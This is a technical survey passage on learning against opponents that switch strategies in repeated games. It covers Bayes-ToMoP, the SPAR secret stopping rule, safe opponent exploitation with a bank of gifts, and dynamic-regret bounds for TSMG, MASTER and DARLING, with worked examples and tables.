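$$c \leftarrow \begin{cases} F\,\bigl[(1-\lambda)c + \lambda\bigr] & \text{if } v_i \ge v_{i-1},\\[4pt] F\,c\,\dfrac{\log v_i}{\log(v_i-\delta)} & \text{if } \delta < v_i < v_{i-1},\\[8pt] F\,\lambda & \text{if } v_i \le \delta. \end{cases}$$

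The adjustment rate $\lambda$ and the threshold $\delta$ are both 0.7 in the experiments, and $c$ starts at 0.3. The switch $F$ is 1 or 0 and flips when the win rate is at or below $\delta$. When $F$ is 0, the agent ignores its prediction and uses only the zero-order belief. If that fails too, $F$ returns to 1 and the agent tries the prediction again.

With these settings, one game without a fall in the win rate raises $c$ from 0.3 to 0.79. Any fall cuts $c$ by at least 90%, even if the agent is still winning most games. So the agent is quick both to drop its prediction and to return to it.

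### The Bayes-ToMoP experiments

Yang and colleagues tested a tabular version and a deep version, which uses DQN to learn its responses. One test was soccer on a 7-by-7 grid, with six opponent strategies. The opponent either switched among stationary strategies, used Bayesian Policy Reuse itself, or alternated between those two ways of playing. All its strategies were in the agent's library. These are the deep versions' win rates:

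| Agent | Switches among stationary strategies | Uses Bayesian Policy Reuse | Alternates between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPR+ | 99.4% | 49.8% | 66.3% |
| DRON | 76.5% | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| Deep BPR+ | 99.5% | 71.6% | 78.9% |
| Bayes-ToMoP | 98.2% | 99.8% | 98.5% |

BPR+ wins only half its games against an opponent that also uses BPR+, since neither can gain an advantage over the other. Bayes-ToMoP predicts that opponent's choices almost perfectly. Against the stationary strategies, Bayes-ToMoP loses slightly more often than BPR+ and Deep BPR+, partly because it needs time to find out that the opponent isn't reasoning about it.

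Bayes-ToMoP's win rate is 1.3 percentage points lower than Deep BPR+'s against stationary switchers, but 28 points higher against the BPR opponent. If all opponents were of these two types, Bayes-ToMoP would win more games overall as long as at least about 1 in 20 used BPR. The tabular version gave similar results in a second game, in which a hunter had to catch a thief at one of several goals.

How much the agent gains depends on how closely its assumption matches the opponent's reasoning. Bayes-ToMoP assumes that its opponent reasons one level below it, as the BPR opponent does. When two Bayes-ToMoP agents played each other, neither gained an advantage. Adding another level of reasoning would restore the advantage only until the opponent added one too. Yang and colleagues stopped at the first level, citing earlier work that found no further benefit beyond two levels.

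Reasoning about expectations didn't help with unseen strategies. When the soccer opponent started from a new square and approached the goal from a new direction, the deep versions of Bayes-ToMoP and BPR+ learned a response from scratch at about the same speed. The separate Deep BPR+ algorithm did better because it started from a distilled network. DRON, with its fixed set of experts, failed.

Yang and colleagues also prove that Bayes-ToMoP identifies any strategy in its library with probability 1. The proof assumes that the opponent keeps the strategy and that the results favour the right model, so it doesn't cover an opponent that changes strategy just before the agent reaches its conclusion. The learning-phase trick could also work against Bayes-ToMoP.

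### When past wins are a poor guide

Bayes-ToMoP gives a prediction more weight when the agent has been winning, and every library stores how well each response did in the past. Both the weights and the stored results become unreliable if the opponent learns from its defeats. Lyu and Xu (2026) illustrate this in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* with a game played on a pile of eight stones. The players take turns removing one or two stones, and whoever takes the last one wins. The opponent starts by taking two. If the agent also takes two, four stones remain, and the agent can win only if the opponent now makes a mistake. Each time the opponent meets that position, it becomes less likely to make the mistake.

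Suppose the opponent makes a losing mistake with probability 0.9 in the first game, and this probability falls by 5% after each game as the opponent gains practice. The agent can expect to win about seven of the first ten games while it collects data, but its chance of winning the eleventh is 54%.

Lyu and Xu ask how an agent can use practice games to choose a policy that still wins the next game with at least a target probability $q$. They first prove that a rule for when to stop practicing is useless if it depends only on the game results. The opponent sees the same results, so it can predict when the agent will stop, then repair its own weakness just before the next game. Deciding at random whether to use the policy after stopping doesn't help, so the agent has to keep the stopping time itself partly random and secret.

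Their rule, SPAR, draws a secret number between 0 and 1 before practice begins. As the wins accumulate, the agent adds at most $\varepsilon$ per game to a running total, and it stops when the total passes the secret number. No matter when the opponent decides to repair its weakness, the chance that the agent then chooses the spoiled policy is at most $\varepsilon$.

This protection requires a lot of practice. If the policy's true chance of winning exceeds the target by $\Delta$, the number of games needed is of order

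$$\frac{q(1-q)}{\varepsilon\,\Delta^2}.$$

Against an opponent that never adapts, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ would replace $1/\varepsilon$, which for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ means about 3 instead of 20. The proven lower and upper bounds are far apart. For $q = 0.6$ and $\Delta = 0.05$, the agent needs at least 120 games, and 102,400 are enough. The advantage also has to last that long, so no amount of practice is enough if the opponent learns quickly.

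In two simulations, the agent had four candidate policies, and the only good one slowly lost its advantage. A version of SPAR that first screens the candidates chose correctly in 94.5% of runs in one simulation and 96.7% in the other, using about 15,000 and 13,400 games on average. In a third simulation, with two candidates, the opponent improved after particular numbers of losses. SPAR chose correctly in 97.1% of runs, compared with 53.3% for a standard likelihood-ratio test with a fixed alternative.

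Results in short games are less encouraging. Lyu and Xu replayed rock-paper-scissors matches between 21 people and a bot that learns which of its opponent's moves tend to follow which. Starting from round 100 of each match, the agent looked for a pattern that would beat the bot at least 55% of the time. With 80 rounds to practise, the SPAR method found a pattern that still worked in 8.8% of replays, compared with 4.8% for the likelihood-ratio test. With 200 rounds, SPAR's success rate fell to 1.6% because it spent longer on its first screening test, which gave the bot time to learn the pattern.

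SPAR also assumes that once the opponent has repaired a weakness, it doesn't return while the agent keeps using the same policy. This assumption fits an opponent that learns from defeat, but not one that deliberately plays badly again as bait. A secret threshold is still useful against such an opponent. If the DriftER agent secretly chose at random whether two or three errors would trigger each possible alarm, the opponent could no longer defect twice without a substantial risk of detection.

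### Safe exploitation

An agent can also limit what any opponent could win from it, without predicting how the opponent reasons. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees the agent an average payoff of at least $v$, the value of the game. The agent usually earns more against a weak opponent by deviating from that policy, but a clever opponent can then exploit the agent.

McCracken and Bowling, in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, proposed choosing strategies whose worst-case payoff is at most $\epsilon$ below a safe value, and changing $\epsilon$ during play. Their guarantee holds only as the number of rounds goes to infinity. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, showed how to guarantee the value of the game over a finite number of rounds while still exploiting the opponent's mistakes, which they had earlier conjectured to be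 impossible.

Their agent risks only what the opponent has already given away. A "gift" is a strategy that does worse than a best response against some equilibrium policy of the agent's. The agent keeps a bank $k$, which starts at zero. After playing policy $\pi_t$ against the opponent's move $b_t$, it updates the bank by

$$k_{t+1} = k_t + u(\pi_t, b_t) - v.$$

Here $u(\pi_t,b_t)$ is the agent's average payoff over its own random choices, rather than the amount it actually won. Lucky winnings don't count as a gift, because an agent that risked them could fall below the value of the game on average. In each round, the agent plays the best response to its opponent model among the policies whose average payoff is at least $v-k$ against any opponent.

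Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move earns zero on average against an equal mix. Suppose, then, that the opponent also has a "dud" move, which gives the agent half a point whatever it plays. A win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, so the value of the game is still 0. The agent believes throughout that the opponent favours rock, but from round 5 the opponent switches to scissors:

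| Round | Bank before | Agent's policy | Opponent's move | Average payoff | Bank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Equal mix | Rock | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | Equal mix | Dud | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 75% paper, 25% rock | Rock | +0.75 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.25 | Always paper | Rock | +1 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 2.25 | Always paper | Scissors | −1 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1.25 | Always paper | Scissors | −1 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 58% paper, 33% rock, 8% scissors | Scissors | −0.25 | 0 |
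| 8 | 0 | Equal mix | Scissors | 0 | 0 |

In round 3 the agent can risk half a point. Its loss from scissors would be $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$, exactly the amount it has banked. By round 8 the opponent has won everything back, but it can't win any more. This protection works even if the agent doesn't detect the switch.

A more cautious version plays the equilibrium policy until the bank is at least as large as the amount a full best response could lose. In round 3 it would still play the equal mix, because always playing paper could lose a whole point.

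These methods need an exact equilibrium policy, which nobody can compute for a game as large as no-limit poker. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Jeary and Turrini (2023) therefore replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting policy. In *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) likewise argue that the traditional standard is too strict when even the agent's ordinary policy is exploitable.

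The agent can also accept a small fixed risk instead of waiting for gifts, as in Li and Huang's Leduc hold'em experiments. They compute a restricted response, a best reply to an opponent that follows the agent's model with probability $p$ and otherwise plays freely. Against one opponent with many small weaknesses, $p = 0.5$ captured 46% of the possible gain while exposing the agent to only 6% of the full best response's worst-case loss. Alternating at random between equilibrium play and a best response was much riskier, exposing the agent to an average loss of 2.04 chips a hand when the limit was 0.15.

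*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* applies the same limit to exploration, requiring every policy the agent uses, even those meant only to gather information, to stay within a fixed distance of its guaranteed value. The opponent then can't exploit drift exploration beyond that limit, but the agent may have to forgo the most informative probes.

### Prediction or protection

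In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, an opponent that always plays rock never gives the agent a gift. An agent that strictly follows Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule would therefore play the equal mix forever and earn nothing on average, while BPR+ with the right model would soon win every round. Over 100 rounds, the safe agent would give up almost 100 points. Poker opponents can give more gifts, such as folding a hand that can't lose, but the agent still has to wait for them.

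Modelling the opponent's reasoning avoids that problem if the model is right. But an opponent that reasons one level further than the agent assumes can exploit the agent's response. In the earlier example, the agent expects scissors and plays rock, so an opponent that foresees this will play paper and win. Bayes-ToMoP reduces its confidence when its win rate falls, but it doesn't limit how much it can lose before then.

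A limit on losses can also be too weak outside zero-sum games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent that defects twice and cooperates once leaves the agent with exactly its guaranteed minimum of 1 point a round, so a rule that protected only this minimum would not intervene. The agent needs a model of the cycle to do better. For example, the agent would average 2 points a round by always defecting if the opponent kept to the cycle.

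In zero-sum games, the agent can use a model to choose its response and a separate limit on average loss to decide how far to follow the model. With the loss check used by Li and Huang, a mistake in the model can reduce the agent's winnings but can't raise its average loss above the limit. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) proves that an agent combining equilibrium play with a learning algorithm can exploit weak play in repeated zero-sum games with almost no expected risk. Bayes-ToMoP's predictions could serve as the model in such a system. That seems safer than relying on the predictions alone when a rival may know how the detector works. With a partner, or against an opponent that switches for reasons unrelated to the agent's play, a strict limit would mostly reduce the agent's reward.

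## Regret guarantees when the switching times are unknown

A regret bound limits how much an agent can lose against any opponent that meets certain assumptions, whereas experimental results cover only the opponents tested. R-max#'s recovery theorem and DriftER's result on runs of errors don't limit the total loss over a game with several switches. Newer algorithms have bounds that do, but the usefulness of such a bound depends on its benchmark.

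### Three kinds of regret

Suppose the opponent uses strategies $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_\ell$ over $T$ rounds and switches after rounds $\nu_1,\dots,\nu_{\ell-1}$, with $\nu_0=0$ and $\nu_\ell=T$. Let $\mu^*(\sigma)$ be the best long-run average reward against $\sigma$, and $r_t$ the agent's reward in round $t$. The agent's dynamic regret is

$$R(T)=\sum_{m=1}^{\ell}(\nu_m-\nu_{m-1})\,\mu^*(\sigma_m)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

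This is how much less reward the agent gets than the omniscient player. External regret compares the agent with the best single policy for the whole game. Nash-value regret compares the agent with the average reward it could guarantee against any opponent.

These measures can give very different results. In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two friends each choose a concert without consulting the other. The agent earns 1 point if both choose Bach, 0.5 if both choose Stravinsky and 0 if they choose differently. Suppose the opponent starts with Stravinsky and switches every 100 rounds for 1,000 rounds. The agent chooses the best reply to the opponent's frequencies over all past rounds, so it chooses Stravinsky only if the opponent has done so more than two thirds of the time.

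The agent does well for 100 rounds, then takes 50 rounds to change to Bach. After that, Stravinsky's share never exceeds two thirds again, so the agent always chooses Bach and earns nothing in the remaining Stravinsky phases. It finishes with 500 points:

| Benchmark | Benchmark's points | Agent's regret |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient player | 750 | 250 |
| Best single action, always Bach | 500 | 0 |
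| Guaranteed average, by choosing Bach a third of the time | 333 | −167 |

The agent has no external regret even though it earns a third less than the omniscient player. Its dynamic regret is a quarter of a point per round for any even number of equal phases, including just two phases of 500 rounds, so one switch is enough to make it grow in proportion to the length of the game. *Thompson Sampling for Markov Games with Piecewise Stationary Opponent Policies* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) proves a similar result for a learner that samples its opponent model from a belief based on all past data. From here on, "regret" means dynamic regret unless stated otherwise.

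### Scheduled restarts

Even an agent that knows the switching times has to learn each new strategy. Finding out which of two actions is better by $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds, and the agent loses about $1/\epsilon$ points meanwhile. In the hardest case for a game of $T$ rounds, $\epsilon$ is about $1/\sqrt T$ and the loss is about $\sqrt T$. With $\ell$ equal phases, the total is $\ell\sqrt{T/\ell}=\sqrt{\ell T}$, and no agent can guarantee a smaller order of regret. In the DARLING paper, Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that the corresponding limit for games divided into episodes is of order $\sqrt{SAH^3NT}$, with $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode, $N$ switches and $T$ episodes.

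The simplest way to forget old data is to restart learning every $W$ rounds. Learning then costs about $\sqrt W$ in each of $T/W$ periods, and each switch can spoil up to $W$ rounds, so the regret is roughly

$$\frac{T}{\sqrt W}+\ell W.$$

The best choice is $W=(T/2\ell)^{2/3}$, which gives regret of order $\ell^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, this is about 3,900 for six phases in 100,000 rounds, compared with 775 for $\sqrt{\ell T}$.

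UCRL2, an optimistic learning algorithm from 2010, can be restarted on a schedule that requires the number of phases, $\ell$, but not $T$. It restarts at rounds $i^3/\ell^2$ for $i=1,2,\dots$, so the gaps between restarts grow. With six phases in 100,000 rounds, it restarts about 150 times, although the opponent switches only five times.

### TSMG: restarting after a detected switch

DiGiovanni and Tewari's algorithm, TSMG, restarts only when the opponent's behaviour seems to have changed. The agent knows the rules and payoffs, sees the opponent's actions, and describes the possible strategies with a few parameters, such as the weights in a mixture of Bully and Tit-for-Tat. It then repeats these steps:

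1. It draws one strategy at random from its belief and computes the best response. This is Thompson sampling, which explores because an uncertain belief produces varied draws.
2. It plays that response for an epoch of at least $L$ steps, which ends when the game next returns to a chosen state $s_0$. It updates its belief after every opponent action.
3. For each of the last two epochs, it calculates the share of visits to state $s$ in which the opponent took action $a$. With $\hat M(s,a)$ and $\hat M'(s,a)$ as the two sets of shares, it computes

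$$d=\max_s\sum_a\bigl|\hat M(s,a)-\hat M'(s,a)\bigr|.$$

4. If $d>b$, it resets its belief to the one it started with.

The distance $d$ lies between 0 and 2. For example, if the opponent's rate of defection in some state rises from 10% to 50%, the distance is $0.4+0.4=0.8$.

DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that the expected regret is at most of order

$$\ell+\sqrt{\ell\,T\log(T\log T)},$$

which matches the best possible rate up to logarithms. The theorem has four main assumptions:

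1. Each phase lasts at least two epochs and long enough for Thompson sampling to learn.
2. The game keeps returning to $s_0$ whichever best response the agent plays.
3. The agent's initial belief gives enough weight to strategies close to the true ones.
4. Some threshold $b$ separates random variation from real switches.

The proof first shows that without false alarms, the agent's regret within a phase is about the square root of the phase's length, as it would be against a fixed opponent. The chance of a false alarm in each phase is at most $1/\sqrt{\ell T}$, because action frequencies over a long epoch are close to the true probabilities. The agent also detects each switch within two epochs, with the same small chance of failure. If either error occurs, the proof assumes the maximum regret in every remaining round. That adds at most about $T/\sqrt{\ell T}$ per phase for each kind of error,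 or a small multiple of $\sqrt{\ell T}$ in total. If neither occurs, the agent loses at most two epochs after each switch and then in effect starts a new game with one fewer switch.

The threshold has to allow for switches in the middle of an epoch. If half of an epoch's data come from each strategy, its frequencies lie halfway between the two, and the comparisons with the epochs before and after it each show only half the change. So $b$ must be less than $\epsilon/2$, where $\epsilon$ is now the smallest distance between successive strategies. Let $p$ be the smallest long-run share of time the game spends in any state. Leaving out a term that makes the range narrower still, the theorem requires

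$$\sqrt{\frac{128A}{Lp}\ln\Bigl[2S(A+1)\sqrt{\ell T}\Bigl(\frac TL-1\Bigr)\Bigr]}\;\le\; b\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon}{2}-\sqrt{\frac{32A}{Lp}\ln\bigl[2S(A+1)\sqrt{\ell T}\bigr]}.$$

Since $\epsilon$ can't exceed 2, $b$ must be below 1. The experiments used $b = 1.5$, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. A lower $b$ wouldn't have helped. In the prisoner's dilemma test, the agent remembered the last two rounds, which gives 16 states. Even if the agent visited them equally often, the test's 2,500-step epochs would put the lower limit on $b$ at about 4.9, while $d$ can never exceed 2. For the guarantee to cover any $b$, an epoch would need about 130,000 steps, and a game with six phases would need about 1.6 million.

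### How TSMG did in practice

The experiments test the method outside its guarantee. DiGiovanni and Tewari did not make epochs end at a particular state $s_0$, because no state clearly met the assumption. They ran games of 100,000 steps with six phases, with 30 games on each of ten random switching schedules. They averaged the results for each schedule and took the worst of the ten averages. The baselines were Thompson sampling without resets and Thompson sampling with UCRL2's schedule.

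In the prisoner's dilemma, TSMG's regret grew roughly like $\sqrt T$, while both baselines had far higher regret. In a grid game in which two players tried to reach the same goal without colliding, TSMG had less than half the baselines' regret. It also had the lowest regret in a larger game combining the prisoner's dilemma with Bach or Stravinsky. This is good evidence that detection can help under conditions the theorem doesn't cover, but the choice of games favoured detection. DiGiovanni and Tewari left out a second grid game because the agent could earn the best reward even with inaccurate opponent models, so false alarms would have done more harm than missed switches.

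In plain Bach or Stravinsky, TSMG still beat the baselines, but its regret grew almost in proportion to time, probably because most of the opponent's switches were below the threshold. In each phase, the opponent put 85% of the weight on one of four base strategies and 5% on each of the others. The true distances between successive strategies were 0.27, 1.07, 1.6, 0.8 and 0.27, so only one of the five switches exceeded the threshold. In the prisoner's dilemma, every distance was 1.6, just above the threshold. A version that compared the strategies' estimated parameters instead of action frequencies did better in Bach or Stravinsky, although it has no proven bound.

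The bound's first term, $\ell$, also omits a constant that can be large in practice. This constant covers the detection delay of up to two epochs per switch. Here the delay could be 5,000 steps for each of five switches, a total of 25,000 steps or a quarter of the game, compared with 775 for $\sqrt{\ell T}$.

### MASTER and its critics

TSMG's threshold depends on facts about the game and the opponent that the agent may not know. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, designed MASTER to need no information about the number or size of the changes. MASTER can use any learning algorithm that has low regret in an unchanging environment and produces optimistic estimates of the best achievable reward.

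MASTER plays in blocks of $2^n$ rounds. One copy of the learner covers the whole block, and fresh copies start at random for shorter stretches of $2^m$ rounds. If the learner's regret grows like $\sqrt T$, each possible stretch gets a fresh copy with probability $2^{-(n-m)/2}$. A 16-round block then contains, on average, four one-round copies, about three two-round copies and two four-round copies. The shortest copy covering the current round chooses the action, and the others pause.

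The fresh copies provide drift exploration, so they can expose a shadowed switch. MASTER restarts if either of two tests fails:

- Test 1 fails if a copy's average reward is well above the lowest optimistic estimate in the block, which suggests that the environment has improved.
- Test 2 fails if the average reward since the start of the block is well below the optimistic estimates, which suggests that the environment has become worse.

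Wei and Luo state a regret bound of order

$$\min\bigl\{\sqrt{\ell T},\;\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt T\bigr\},$$

up to logarithms, where $\Delta$ is the total amount of change. In a continuing game without episodes, the agent also has to know how long it can take to get from one state to another. Otherwise the bound has an extra $T^{3/4}$ term.

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, asked whether the tests can ever raise an alarm in a game of realistic length. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither test's statistic can exceed 1. The threshold for Test 2 after $t$ rounds is at least

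$$\frac{18\,(\log_2 T+1)\,\ln T}{\sqrt t},$$

and Test 1 has 54 in place of 18. In a game of 100,000 rounds, the thresholds never fall below 11.5 and 34.6. For both tests to be able to raise an alarm, the game must last at least 1.24 billion rounds. (By the same formula, Test 2 alone needs about 80 million.) The regret bound, with its constants and logarithms, also exceeds the largest possible loss until $T$ reaches about $4\times10^{14}$.

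The experiments used bandits with five options and up to 100,000 rounds. MASTER declared no changes in any setting and performed much like an algorithm that restarts at random. With ten evenly spaced changes of moderate size, a method based on the generalised likelihood ratio declared 8.3 changes on average. The same method declared an average of 1.2 changes when the worst option became the best by only 0.005 to 0.05. Missing such small changes adds little regret per round. The methods with change detectors generally had the lowest regret in both cases.

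Gerogiannis and colleagues also analysed random restarts for an agent that knows how often changes occur. If the agent loses only about $c$ points while learning the best option, where $c$ grows logarithmically with $T$, and changes occur with probability $\eta$ per round, the best restart probability is about $\sqrt{\eta/c}$. The regret is then of order $\sqrt{\ell T}$ up to logarithmic factors. Restarts without detection can therefore match the best rate when one option is clearly better than the rest. The $T^{2/3}$ rate applies when the options are hard to tell apart.

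The later DARLING paper explains the error in MASTER's proof. Wei and Luo condition on an event that changes the probability of starting a fresh copy, but they use the unconditional probability. For DARLING, Gerogiannis and colleagues prove regret of order $\sqrt{SAH^3NT}$ up to logarithmic factors, which matches their lower bound. This result requires that the switches be far enough apart and that random play can reach the states where behaviour changes.

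### When the opponent's actions are hidden

TSMG requires observations of the opponent's actions. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, study games in which the agent observes only the state and its own reward. Earlier work had shown that external regret in such games can grow exponentially with episode length, so they use a weaker measure called empirical Nash-value regret. Its benchmark is the reward the agent could guarantee if the opponent had to choose, in each state, from the strategies it used during the game.

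In Bach or Stravinsky, if the opponent always chooses Stravinsky, the benchmark for empirical Nash-value regret is 0.5, the reward for the best response. If the opponent uses both actions in different phases, the benchmark falls to one third, even though a player who always knew the opponent's action would average 0.75 over phases of equal length. An agent can therefore have low regret and still respond badly to every switch.

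Over $K$ episodes, their algorithm's regret by this measure is at most of order

$$\min\bigl\{\sqrt K+(CK)^{1/3},\;\sqrt{\ell K}\bigr\}$$

up to logarithms. Here $C$ measures how far the opponent's strategies are, in total, from one fixed worst-case mixture of them. A single switch can make $C$ proportional to $K$, so the second expression matters when switches are rare. For two phases in a million episodes, $\sqrt{\ell K}$ is about 1,400, compared with about 10,000 for $K^{2/3}$.

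The algorithm starts with a learner suited to a fixed opponent. It adds up the differences between the learner's optimistic estimates and its actual rewards, and restarts the learner when the total exceeds what a fixed opponent could plausibly cause, so each of these restarts indicates at least one switch. After four restarts, the algorithm tries a version that updates its estimates more often and tolerates a more variable opponent. If that version also keeps restarting, the algorithm tries a still more tolerant one after 16 restarts, then another after 64, and so on. The agent doesn't need to know $C$ or $\ell$.

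Against a fixed opponent, the bound becomes $\sqrt K$, with regret measured against the best response. In the worst case, the bound becomes $K^{2/3}$ and also bounds ordinary Nash-value regret, matching the best earlier result. Liu and colleagues leave open whether $K^{2/3}$ can be improved, since the best known lower bound is $\sqrt K$.

### Counting the opponent's reactions

Standard external regret compares what a player earned with what another policy would have earned against the same opponent moves. Suppose two Tit-for-Tat players cooperate throughout a game and earn 3 points a round each. Either player would have earned 4 points a round by defecting against the same moves, so its external regret is 1 point a round, even though the other player would have responded by defecting too.

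*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) proposes "repeated policy regret", which replays the whole game with the alternative policy and lets the opponent react. Under this measure, mutual Tit-for-Tat has almost no regret. TSMG already accounts for reactions that depend on the current state, but this measure also covers reactions to a longer history. It still treats the changes in the opponent's rule over time as fixed, so it doesn't capture an opponent that would have changed its rule in response to better play.

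Low regret of this kind is possible only if the opponent's memory is imperfect. Otherwise, the opponent could choose how to treat the agent forever based on the agent's first move, and the agent would discover this too late. The benchmark must also have imperfect memory and must not change its policy too quickly.

One of their algorithms has a regret guarantee against opponents whose total change is small, even if it includes a few abrupt switches. If the opponent's and the benchmark's changes add up to $\Delta_T$, the algorithm needs on the order of $\Delta_T/\epsilon^4$ rounds to reduce average regret to $\epsilon$. For $\Delta_T=5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is about 50,000 rounds before constants and logarithms. The guarantee also requires every player to take every action with some minimum probability, which excludes exact Tit-for-Tat but allows a version that makes occasional mistakes.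 The algorithm is not yet a practical replacement for switch detection because its updates use the opponent's action probabilities for every recent history, whereas an agent in a real game usually sees only the action taken.

### What the bounds mean for a short game

Dividing $\sqrt{\ell T}$ by $T$ gives an average regret of $1/\sqrt{T/\ell}$, which depends only on the average length of a phase, so playing longer doesn't reduce the average loss if the opponent keeps switching at the same rate. With phases of 200 rounds, rewards between 0 and 4, and a hidden constant of 1, the formula gives about 0.28 points a round. BPR+ lost about 0.15 points a round in its 2,000-round test with phases of that length. The formula therefore gives only a rough idea of the scale of the loss, not a forecast or a guarantee.

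A regret rate is also a poor guide to which algorithm to use. The rate for scheduled restarts is worse than $\sqrt{\ell T}$ by a factor of $(T/\ell)^{1/6}$, which is only 2.4 for phases of 200 rounds. Differences in the hidden constants could easily outweigh that, so a designer should compare scheduled restarts and detectors in simulated games of the intended length. It helps to check first whether the detector's statistic can reach its threshold in such a game, a simple calculation that would have exposed the problem with MASTER.

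These bounds also don't account for a library. TSMG, MASTER and DARLING start learning again after every detected switch, so their guarantees are the same whether ten phases repeat three strategies or use ten different ones. An agent that recognises returning strategies has to learn only three responses in the first case, which may matter more in a short game than a better regret rate.
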